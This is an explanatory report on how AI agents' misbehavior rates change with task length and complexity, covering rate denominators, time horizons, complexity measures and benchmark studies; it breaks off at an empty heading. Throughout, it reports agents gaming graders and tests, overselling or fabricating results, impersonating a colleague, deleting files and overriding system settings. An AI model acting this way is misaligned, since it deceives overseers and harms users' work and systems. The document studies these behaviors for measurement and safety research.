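# How AI agents' misbehavior rates change with task length and complexity

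## What a misbehavior rate is and what it means for it to rise

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web, and send messages. People give agents jobs such as fixing a bug or training a small model, and the agent works through the job over many rounds, usually with nobody approving each one. A misbehavior rate measures how often an agent does something it should not have done along the way. The software jobs that the best agents can finish about half the time have grown from roughly an hour of human work in early 2025 to more than a working day in 2026, so it matters whether the rate rises with the length of the job.

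The software around the model is called the scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes it as a layer between the model and the outside world that turns incoming information into text for the model and turns the model's text back into actions. A step is one turn of this loop, in which the model reads what has happened so far and writes some output, and the scaffold carries out whatever the output asks for and returns the result to the model. A tool call is a request to the scaffold to do something, such as open a file or run a command. A step often contains one tool call, but it can contain several, or none if the model only writes a plan.

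A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It starts with the instruction and can end when the agent declares itself finished or when it hits a limit on time or text. The same agent can behave differently each time it tries the same task, so evaluators repeat runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, starts six runs for each task, or about a thousand in a full evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

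### What counts as misbehavior

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent can't find the bug, so it rewrites the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does. Cheating the measure of success like this is called reward hacking. The agent might also read a rule in the project's documentation against changing a certain settings file, then change the file anyway to finish faster. Or it might run short of disk space and delete a folder of the user's photographs.

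All of these are misbehavior, which is any action that breaks a stated or plainly implied constraint, cheats the measure of success, or does avoidable harm. The definition includes plainly implied constraints to cover cases like the photographs, because people don't write "do not delete my photographs" into a request to fix a program and shouldn't have to.

Real agents misbehave in similar ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working mainly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On very difficult tasks in long, unsupervised runs, the researcher found that cheating was "quite common" and that the agents did not make it clear in their write-ups. Less often, the researcher saw agents use access keys they shouldn't, change options they weren't supposed to change, or delete files. Most of the trouble came on larger and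 harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. That pattern is central to this subject, but the account is one heavy user's impression, based on work the researcher describes as unlike typical use, and it includes no measured rate.

An agent that tries to find a bug, can't, and says so has failed without misbehaving. An agent that misreads a test log and wrongly announces success has made a mistake. But an agent that announces that the tests passed when it never ran them has misbehaved, because it could have truthfully reported that it hadn't run them. The distinction isn't always this clear. Redwood Research acknowledges that for many of its own examples, it can't tell how much of the problem is misalignment and how much is a lack of capability.

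Refusal is also separate from misbehavior. An agent that declines a request to write malware scores zero on the task but has behaved well. Tests of refusal start with a harmful request, whereas misbehavior in the sense used here usually starts with an acceptable request that the agent carries out in an unacceptable way.

### Misbehavior per what?

A misbehavior rate is a count of misbehavior divided by a total, such as the number of sessions. Researchers searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for overselling, meaning reports to the user that made the work sound more complete or better tested than the agent's own record supported. A language model judged each transcript against a written rubric, and a second model then argued against every verdict of "severe", a label for cases with serious consequences or flagrant conduct. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions. In one such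 session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to questions the agent had meant to ask the user. The agent made up the answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions.

The denominator of that 1.8% is the session. A session with ten false reports counts once, exactly like a session with one, and a session of five minutes counts as much as one that lasts all day. A later apology doesn't take a session off the list either, because the judge scored each transcript at its worst point. All else equal, then, a longer session has more chances to end up in the 1.8%, and the figure alone can't show whether agents oversell more readily in long sessions. (A session is also a looser unit than a run, since a user may give several tasks in the course of one.)

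An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of denominator matters. An agent makes 100 runs at short tasks and 100 at long ones, and no run contains more than one misbehavior. An opportunity is a moment when the agent could take a forbidden shortcut, for instance when the tests are failing and it has permission to edit them. Cheating on a test scores 1 point for severity, and deleting a folder of the user's files scores 10. The agent cheats twice and deletes a folder twice on the short tasks, while on the long tasks it cheats twelve times and deletes nothing.

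| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 | |
| Steps | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Opportunities | 20 | 60 | |
| Misbehaviors | 4 | 12 | |
| Severity points | 22 | 12 | |
| Misbehavior per run | 4% | 12% | triples |
| Misbehavior per step | 0.4% | 0.12% | falls by 70% |
| Misbehavior per opportunity | 20% | 20% | none |
| Severity points per run | 0.22 | 0.12 | falls by almost half |

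Someone could truthfully report that this agent gets worse on long tasks, gets better, or stays the same, depending on the denominator. "The misbehavior rate rises with task length" is meaningful only when the speaker names the denominator and keeps both it and the agent the same across task lengths.

Which rate to use depends on who needs it. A person about to hand over a long job wants the rate per run, because they will have to deal with the results of the whole run. A reviewer who can check only a limited number of actions a day may prefer the rate per step, but that rate depends on how the agent divides up its work. METR notes that agents can often write code in one shot where a human would go back and forth. An agent that works this way takes few steps, so a single act of cheating gives it a higher rate per step than it would give an agent that edits line by line.

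Severity weights depend on a judgment about how bad each act is, and that judgment can determine whether the weighted rate rises or falls with task length. If deleting a folder counts 2 points instead of 10, the short tasks score 0.06 points per run and the long tasks still score 0.12, so the weighted rate doubles instead of falling.

Opportunities are the hardest of these to count. Somebody has to decide what qualifies as an opening, and agents create some of their own, for example by searching a disk for passwords that the task never called for. The effort is worth it, though, because opportunities split the rate per run into two parts:

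misbehaviors per run = opportunities per run × misbehaviors per opportunity

This is 0.2 × 20% = 4% for the short tasks and 0.6 × 20% = 12% for the long ones. The rate triples entirely because the long tasks have three times as many openings, since the agent takes one opening in five on both kinds of task.

### Capability and propensity

That one in five is an estimate of what researchers call a propensity, which is an agent's tendency to behave in a certain way when it is able to and has the opportunity. A capability is what the agent can do when it tries. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains, so it has the capability without the propensity.

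A misbehavior rate depends on both an agent's ability to misbehave and its inclination to do so. An agent that can't work out how the tests are stored won't tamper with them, however inclined it might be to cheat, and a low rate would then reflect its limited skill.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that nobody has shown you can measure a language model's propensity to misbehave by asking it what it would do. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model how it would act, often with a short list of answers to choose from. An agent at work instead receives a long stream of files, messages and tool results that may never state the relevant facts, and it has a much wider range of possible actions. The two researchers call their evidence preliminary and treat the issue as open. Until someone settles the question, it is safer to estimate misbehavior from runs in which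 the agent could really have misbehaved.

### The time horizon

Plotting misbehavior against task length requires a way to measure length and a way to fit a curve. METR has worked out both for task success. Its time horizon is the best-known example of a degradation curve, which is a fitted curve of success or safe behavior against task length or complexity.

METR begins by timing people. Skilled professionals attempt each task under roughly the same conditions as the agents, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, mostly in software, with typically about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve:

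log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success on tasks of that length, α sets the overall level of the agent's curve, and β sets how much its odds of success shrink each time task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the agent's 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks about 2 hours 17 minutes long. If β were 0.6, a number invented here to illustrate the curve, that chance would fall to about 35% on tasks twice as long and about 23% on tasks four times as long. GPT-5 would reach 80% only on tasks of about 28 minutes or less.

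The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently differ in other ways that affect whether an agent succeeds.

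METR also excludes jobs that split easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That is sensible for measuring ability, but an agent that works through all the problems in one run has a thousand chances to cheat, so a job METR counts as short can still be long for the purpose of measuring misbehavior per run.

Published estimates of the horizon have risen quickly, but the latest are less reliable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model was close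 to exhausting the test. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but warned that its tasks could not support measurements above 16 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

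The human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Human time also tracks difficulty for agents unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

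Plotting safe behavior instead of success on the vertical axis takes more than inverting METR's existing curves. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking and re-score runs where they find it, so the runs not counted as successes may include both cheating and honest failures. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that success always falls as tasks get longer. That is reasonable for success but may not hold for safe behavior, since an agent may be more likely to cheat on a ten-minute task with a badly protected answer file than on a ten-hour task without one.

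Rare events are also hard to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Misbehavior rates are often close to the 1% failure rate at that horizon. If an agent misbehaves in 1.8% of its runs, there is about a one in six chance that 100 runs will include no misbehavior.

In the invented table, longer tasks gave the agent more opportunities to misbehave but did not change its tendency to take them. Real agents might behave the same way, or longer tasks might also make them more likely to take each opportunity. Experiments are needed to find out which. If the tendency does change with the task, it would help to measure how demanding a task is and how safe an agent is on a single scale. Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams, does something similar for questions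 and students. Whether it works for safety is still an open question, and so is whether to measure complexity by human time, step count or something else. People most want to use a curve of misbehavior against task length or complexity to judge tasks longer or harder than any the agent has tried, but a curve fitted to easier tasks may not hold there.

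## Step count, branching, tool count and other measures of complexity

Plotting misbehavior against complexity requires a measure of how complex each task is. The easiest measure to obtain is the number of steps in the run, because every scaffold keeps a log. But the step count depends on both how much work the task needed and how well the run went.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish a task's required horizon, the work it calls for, from a run's realized horizon, the work the agent does. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If the longer runs contain more misbehavior, the same problem may have caused both the extra length and the misbehavior, rather than the length causing the misbehavior.

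### Why the length of a run explains little

Failed runs are usually longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the test set. In *ReCast* (2026), a collection of 2,540 runs, failures averaged 25.9 steps and successes 17.2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. In AI attempts at problems from a public puzzle site, the median failure generated about 2.5 times as much text as the median success.

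*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested whether length itself makes runs fail, using 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Task difficulty alone could produce this difference, because hard tasks take more steps whatever the outcome and also produce more failures. A second analysis compared different agents' runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and found that the successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps against 39.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because the agents differ, and the better ones may simply read more code before editing and test more afterward.

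Failure can also shorten a run. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generated artificial tasks in which an agent has to call a set of functions in the right order. On tasks that required ten calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.3 calls when it succeeded and 1.3 when it failed, apparently because it gave up. GPT-5 averaged 11.5 calls when it succeeded and 13.0 when it failed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) likewise found that failed runs were longer on three of its four task sets and that agents quit early on the fourth.

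Misbehavior can also shorten or lengthen a run. An agent that rewrites the tests at step six might finish at step seven, when an honest repair would have taken forty steps. Another agent might work honestly for two hundred steps before cheating. A plot of misbehavior against realized length would put the first case among the short tasks and the second among the long ones, even if both agents had the same task.

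Realized length, the number of steps an agent actually takes, partly reflects the demands of the task. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, found that strong models take more steps when a task spans several services or starts from a corrupted state. Realized length also works as the denominator for a rate per step. But it fails as an explanation of misbehavior, because the agent's own conduct helps determine it and it is known only after the run ends.

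### Required steps and the HORIZON benchmark

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark built around the length a task requires. It defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, counting actions such as searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating, through to checkout. H* is still 8 if an agent takes fifty clicks. Researchers can determine H* before any agent tries the task, using an expert's demonstration, a solver program or a formal specification.

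H* depends on the tools. If one call can fetch ten people's calendars, the task is nine steps shorter than if each calendar needs its own call, so H* values are comparable only when the tools are the same. H* also counts opening a page and deleting a database equally.

HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal policy can't skip into a single task:

H*(s) = H*(base) + Δ(s)

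Here s is the extension level, and Δ(s) is the number of added actions, which grows with s. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. Breadth extension combines s separate tasks into one job:

H*(s) = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₛ + ε(s)

The last term covers coordination, such as checking that a robot arm hasn't displaced a cylinder while it was stacking cubes.

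The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both well behind current models, in four domains. On web tasks, success collapsed after very few extensions. On operating-system and database tasks, success stayed moderate for longer and then dropped sharply. On tasks with simulated robot arms, success fell steeply from the start. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

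These success rates show where agents start to fail tasks, but not whether they misbehave. The comparison between domains is also rough, because the curves plot success against s, and one level of s adds a different number of actions in each domain. For the web and operating-system tasks, the researchers kept only those that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. It probably solved some of them by luck, which would exaggerate the first drop.

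### Dependency depth

Two tasks with the same number of required steps can differ in how those steps depend on each other. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, draw a plan as a graph, with an arrow from each tool call to any call that depends on it. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), a call depends on an earlier one if it needs that call's output or can work only after that call has succeeded.

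Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain, and breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. Suppose someone asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. One call looks up Google, two calls in sequence find Instagram and then its parent, and a fourth compares the results. The longest chain consists of the two Instagram calls and the comparison, so the depth is 3 and the breadth is 4/3.

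Depth makes a large difference to success, even among tasks with the same step count. Maekawa and colleagues held the number of required calls at ten and varied the depth, which they count in links between calls. GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when nine calls fed straight into the tenth, and less than 30% of the time at depths of four to eight.

The effect of depth on misbehavior is less clear. An early mistake can affect more steps in a long chain, but a long chain of read-only lookups can do little damage. Depth also depends on which solution is measured, and many tasks, including much ordinary office work, have several good ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude scenarios with multiple equally valid paths because their reference solutions were unstable.

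### Branching, and how many branches lead to harm

Branching is the number of live options at each decision, meaning actions that the tools would carry out and that could look like progress. Breadth, by contrast, is the number of calls that could run in parallel. An agent with a command line could type almost anything, so researchers can't list every option and instead count something narrower. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) counts the plausible wrong items in a simulated web environment. All six agents it tested did worse at finding the right item as that number rose.

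A predictor of misbehavior needs the harmful options in particular. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, define them formally:

A_unsafe(s) = A_exec(s) \ A_auth(s)

In this formula, s is the current state of the environment, A_exec is the set of actions the environment would execute, and A_auth is the set the operator has authorized. The backslash means "minus", so what remains is the set of actions that the environment would execute but the operator has not authorized.

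Across 1,200 simulated runs, the agents committed no violations when no forbidden action was available, which is true by construction. When one was available, violations were uncommon while the agent could still see its constraints, but reached 55% when the scaffold had left those constraints out of its summary of the earlier steps. The number of harmful options therefore sets an upper limit on this kind of misbehavior, and how close an agent comes to that limit depends on other factors, such as whether it can still see its constraints.

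Anyone with the list of tools and permissions can work out part of this count before the run, but the rest depends on the path the agent takes.

### Tools available and tools needed

The agent's configuration shows how many tools are available, but counting the tools a task requires takes a worked solution. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports average accuracy across 24 models of 39% on tasks that need a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more.

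Naik and colleagues compared the effects of tool count and sequence length, which they measured in turns, counting calls that could run at the same time as one turn. Accuracy fell as either measure increased, but it fell more steeply with the number of turns. Extra tools reduce performance most when they resemble the right ones. In experiments by Maekawa and colleagues, success rates dropped sharply when the irrelevant functions could exchange data with the needed ones. GPT-5 did better with unrelated extra functions than with none.

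All of these results are about task completion. A raw tool count is a flawed measure for studying misbehavior because adding a calculator raises it as much as adding a tool that moves money.

### Human working time and the size of the solution

Human working time reflects the insight and background knowledge a task requires, which a count of actions cannot. METR's time horizon uses timed attempts by professionals. Holmes and Schmitt had only the puzzle site's public records, which measure time from a puzzle's publication rather than from when a person starts it. They used the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, since those solvers had probably started at publication, and accepted that this understates the time a typical strong solver would need.

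Both methods need either people who have finished the task or an expert's guess. How long a task takes also has little to do with how much damage an agent can do. Cancelling the wrong flight takes a minute and causes real harm, while one of these puzzles can take a strong solver hours and only produces a number.

The size of the reference solution is easier to measure for coding tasks that someone has already fixed, because researchers can count the lines and files the fix changed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve tasks where the fix changed at most ten lines in one file, human annotators had estimated the work at under an hour, and none of the 19 agents succeeded. In one of them, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. Three lines in the saving code would have fixed it, but the best agent edited four files that handle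 the display. A short solution can therefore be hard to find. An agent stuck on such a task may be more likely to cheat than an agent making a long, routine edit, in which case solution size would wrongly predict more cheating on the longer edit.

### External changes

The last candidate measure is the number of changes the agent makes to its environment. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat, which it used to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

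The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. The task didn't authorize it to rename accounts, and nobody restored the old name. The agent waited for a reply to the message but never received one.

In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) show how to count such changes automatically. They ran all 128 functions of a widely used tool-calling benchmark in its own simulators and compared the state before and after each call. They classified the 79 functions that never changed anything as reads and the other 49 as writes. The reference solutions to the benchmark's basic tasks make 1,142 calls: 532 reads, 268 ordinary writes, and 342 destructive calls.

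Deciding whether a write is destructive takes judgment. Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if it reaches a third party or can't be undone. Two people and two language models labeled the functions independently, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. They disagreed about whether overwriting a file deletes data, whether removing an empty folder does, and whether filing a support ticket reaches another person. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses similar classes and adds one for pure tools, such as a calculator, which compute a result without reading stored state.

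Comparing states can miss misbehavior that alters no record, such as telling the user that tests passed when nobody ran them. *Cordon* (2026) instead separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from externally visible effects. It counts the agent's final answer to the user as an external effect, so that category includes false reports.

A reference solution lets researchers count the changes a task requires before an agent runs, but not the extra changes the agent will make. Those extra changes can be a large part of the problem. When Kovalenko and Redchych penalized destructive calls that nobody had requested, the leading model lost 14.5 points.

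### One office task on every measure

In a hypothetical task, a manager asks an agent with twelve tools to move Thursday's budget meeting to a time when Priya and Tom are both free, and to email them the new time. The agent needs five calls to find the meeting, read two calendars, move the meeting and send one email. For four of these calls, it has only one realistic option. When it moves the meeting, it has three, two of which are slots when everyone is free. The third is to open another slot by canceling one of Tom's appointments, which the calendar tool allows but nobody authorized.

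Two changes to the task would each double the required calls. In the first, the manager also names five files of notes from past meetings and asks for a summary of them in the email. This adds five reads with one live option each. In the second, she instead asks the agent to move five of her own room bookings and lists the free rooms. Each move has three live options, because two rooms are free and the booking tool would also let the agent take a third room from a colleague.

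| | Original task | With meeting notes | With room bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required calls | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Live options per call | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Harmful options | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tools available | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tools needed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Dependency depth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Human working time | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Words in the reference solution | 20 | 220 | 30 |
| Required external changes | 2 | 2 | 7 |

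The two longer tasks have the same step count, tool count and depth. The meeting notes task would take a person longer and has a larger solution. But if the agent takes one in five of the harmful options it meets, it will average 0.2 misbehaviors per run with the meeting notes and 1.2 with the room bookings. An experimenter who lengthened tasks only by adding notes to read would therefore see no rise in misbehavior, while one who added bookings would see a sixfold rise.

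The count of six harmful options is a simplification because it treats them all as equally likely to be chosen and leaves out mistakes such as emailing the wrong Tom.

### What a predictor of misbehavior needs

A measure can predict misbehavior only if we can compute it before the run, from the task and the tools alone. That rules out any measure of realized length, including the number of changes an agent made. Two people who score the same task should also get nearly the same answer, which is easy for tool count and hard for branching.

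A measure of complexity should also track an agent's opportunities to cause harm. None of the usual measures of difficulty does this reliably, because they were designed to predict success. Experimenters can instead record harmful options separately and vary them while keeping the required task length fixed.

The hardest requirement for a measure is that it work on tasks nobody has tried yet. Required steps, depth and solution size come from a worked solution, and human time comes from people who have finished the task, so for a task nobody has done, all four are guesses. Permissions are an exception, because an operator who doesn't know how to do the task can still list what the agent's tools would let it delete, send or spend. But the list doesn't show how often the agent will have a chance to take each of those actions, or how likely it is to take them when it does.

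## Experiments that compare shorter and longer tasks

Very few studies have measured misbehavior the same way on short and long tasks. Most include only long tasks or use a measure that also counts honest failures. The closest to a direct comparison comes from programming, where researchers can measure a task's length by the size of the finished program and fix that size before any agent starts.

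### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

For each program, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests that it can run as often as it likes. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, grades the finished program. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. If the program is a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference solution passes both sets. The reward hacking gap is

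Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode, which they paired with several cheaper models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. Agents could pass nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program, but the average gap grew with size. The 90th-percentile gap, which the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The kernel is about 73 times as long as the JSON parser, so the fitted line implies that its 90th-percentile gap is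 about 50 points larger.

Among tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Among tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Each of these maximums comes from a single run, and code size accounts for only about a fifth of the overall variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

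### How much of the gap is cheating

The gap between visible and hidden test scores would measure misbehavior if agents caused it by gaming the visible tests, and some did. In one run, Codex was supposed to write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and looked them up. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the outer program discarded it because the fake one had a higher visible score.

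But when Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most failing programs either had features that worked alone but broke when combined, or mishandled unusual cases. One example is the database with the 65-point gap, where the researchers say the agent was not deliberately hacking.

Honest work can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler outside the benchmark, under human supervision, and nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against the separate test suite that guided the compiler's development. A simpler reading is that SpecBench's hidden tests are harder than its visible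 ones, so any incomplete program will show a gap. That difference in difficulty probably grows with program size, because larger programs have more features to combine.

The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The agents on those tasks seem to have found the combinations too hard.

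Zhao and colleagues compared models by their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found that higher-scoring models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap comes from inability. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap persisted in strong models, though. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods the researchers tried.

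The larger tasks also differ from the smaller ones in language and subject. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines call for Python, while the largest group has eight tasks in C and one in Go. C programmers have to manage memory by hand, and a mistake in one feature can crash the whole program. The smaller tasks include parsers and a small web server, while the larger ones include compilers, databases and the kernel. The grading is uneven too, since one of the large databases has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points of the score.

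Zhao and colleagues report only a curve pooled across all tasks, so their figure of 27 points per tenfold increase in size combines the effect of size with that of any other differences between tasks, such as those between a JSON parser and a kernel. Fitting a curve to only the 16 C tasks, which range from 5,000 to 110,000 lines, would rule out programming language as an explanation.

### Exploits on very long tasks

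Distinguishing cheating from weak work requires reading what the agents did. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited 1,300 runs on 20 software tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The tasks include porting large programs to another language and building copies of commercial web services. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task five times, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours, and all solved less than 30%.

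The researchers gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1 with the help of a language model. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had taken at least one step toward an exploit, such as probing the grading program. A score of 0.85 or more meant its submitted work contained a deliberate way around the grader.

By this standard, agents attempted an exploit in 179 runs (13.8%) and submitted work containing one in 132 (10.2%), about three quarters of the runs with an attempt. They attempted at least one exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted at least one on 10.

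No exploit that the audit found earned any reward, which reflects the design of the graders more than the behavior of the agents. Before release, the researchers had used adversarial agents to look for weaknesses and had patched 12 of them, and the graders gave zero to any run that tripped a tampering check. The audit would have counted a bypass that fooled both the grader and the judge as an honest success, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds.

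The rates varied widely among models on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, never did. The scaffold may also matter. In a closer reading of 526 failed runs, cheating appeared in 57% of GPT-5.5's failures (24 of 42) with Terminus 2, an open-source scaffold, but in 24% of its failures with Codex.

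Tasks of roughly similar length differed just as much. In the closer reading, 25 of 61 failures on a task to rebuild a tool for Java programmers involved cheating, compared with none of 61 on a task to match up networks of proteins. Desai and colleagues note that agents on the Java task discovered and probed the grader's machinery. The protein task offers less to exploit, because the agent hands in a matching and a formula scores it. Differences in the opportunity to cheat could easily outweigh the effect of length.

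Difficulty can also push an agent toward cheating. In one run, an agent decided after about 25 steps that it couldn't feasibly do the task honestly, and started planning how to get past the grader. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as honest attempts at the same task.

*SWE-Marathon* has no short tasks, so none of this shows that long tasks produce more cheating than short ones. Desai and colleagues cite another audit that found exploitable graders in more than 15% of tasks across five benchmarks of command-line work. We can't use that figure as a short-task comparison, because it measures the share of tasks on which an agent could cheat, while *SWE-Marathon* reports the share of runs in which an agent did.

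### Side effects on long office tasks

Outside programming, the longest tests involve ordinary work on a desktop computer. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, while agents on the original averaged about 30 steps.

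For some tasks, the researchers added checks for damage that the task score would miss: leaked passwords and keys, corrupted or deleted documents, a full disk, unsafe programs left running, and changes to the computer's permissions. One agent published a code repository with a secret key in it. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. The researchers report these as individual cases and don't calculate a rate.

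Counts are available for a second analysis of 216 runs, in which two models each attempted all 108 tasks. In about 14% of the runs, the agent extracted hidden data from an application, for example by reading a web page's internal state. In about a third, it bypassed the user interface.

| Runs with the behavior, out of 108 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting hidden application data | 16 | 14 |
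| Going around the visible interface | 27 | 45 |
| of which: changing system settings | 6 | 35 |
| of which: forcing an application to close | 11 | 12 |

The totals include some behavior that isn't clearly misbehavior. A user may not care whether an agent reads a number off the screen or out of the page's code. But the same user would probably object to another behavior counted in the totals, in which an agent repeatedly killed a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

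XLANG Lab and collaborators write that long, realistic tasks expose risks that "rarely appear in simple settings." They don't publish matching counts for the original OSWorld, so this is a judgment rather than a measurement. Even with matching counts, the comparison would be loose because the new tasks involve more applications, and some of them change while the agent is working, when a new email or chat message arrives.

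The researchers sorted the 108 tasks into five groups by how long they take a human. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. The researchers report unsafe behaviors only as totals, so we can't tell whether those behaviors were more common in the groups with longer tasks.

### What kind of error grows with length

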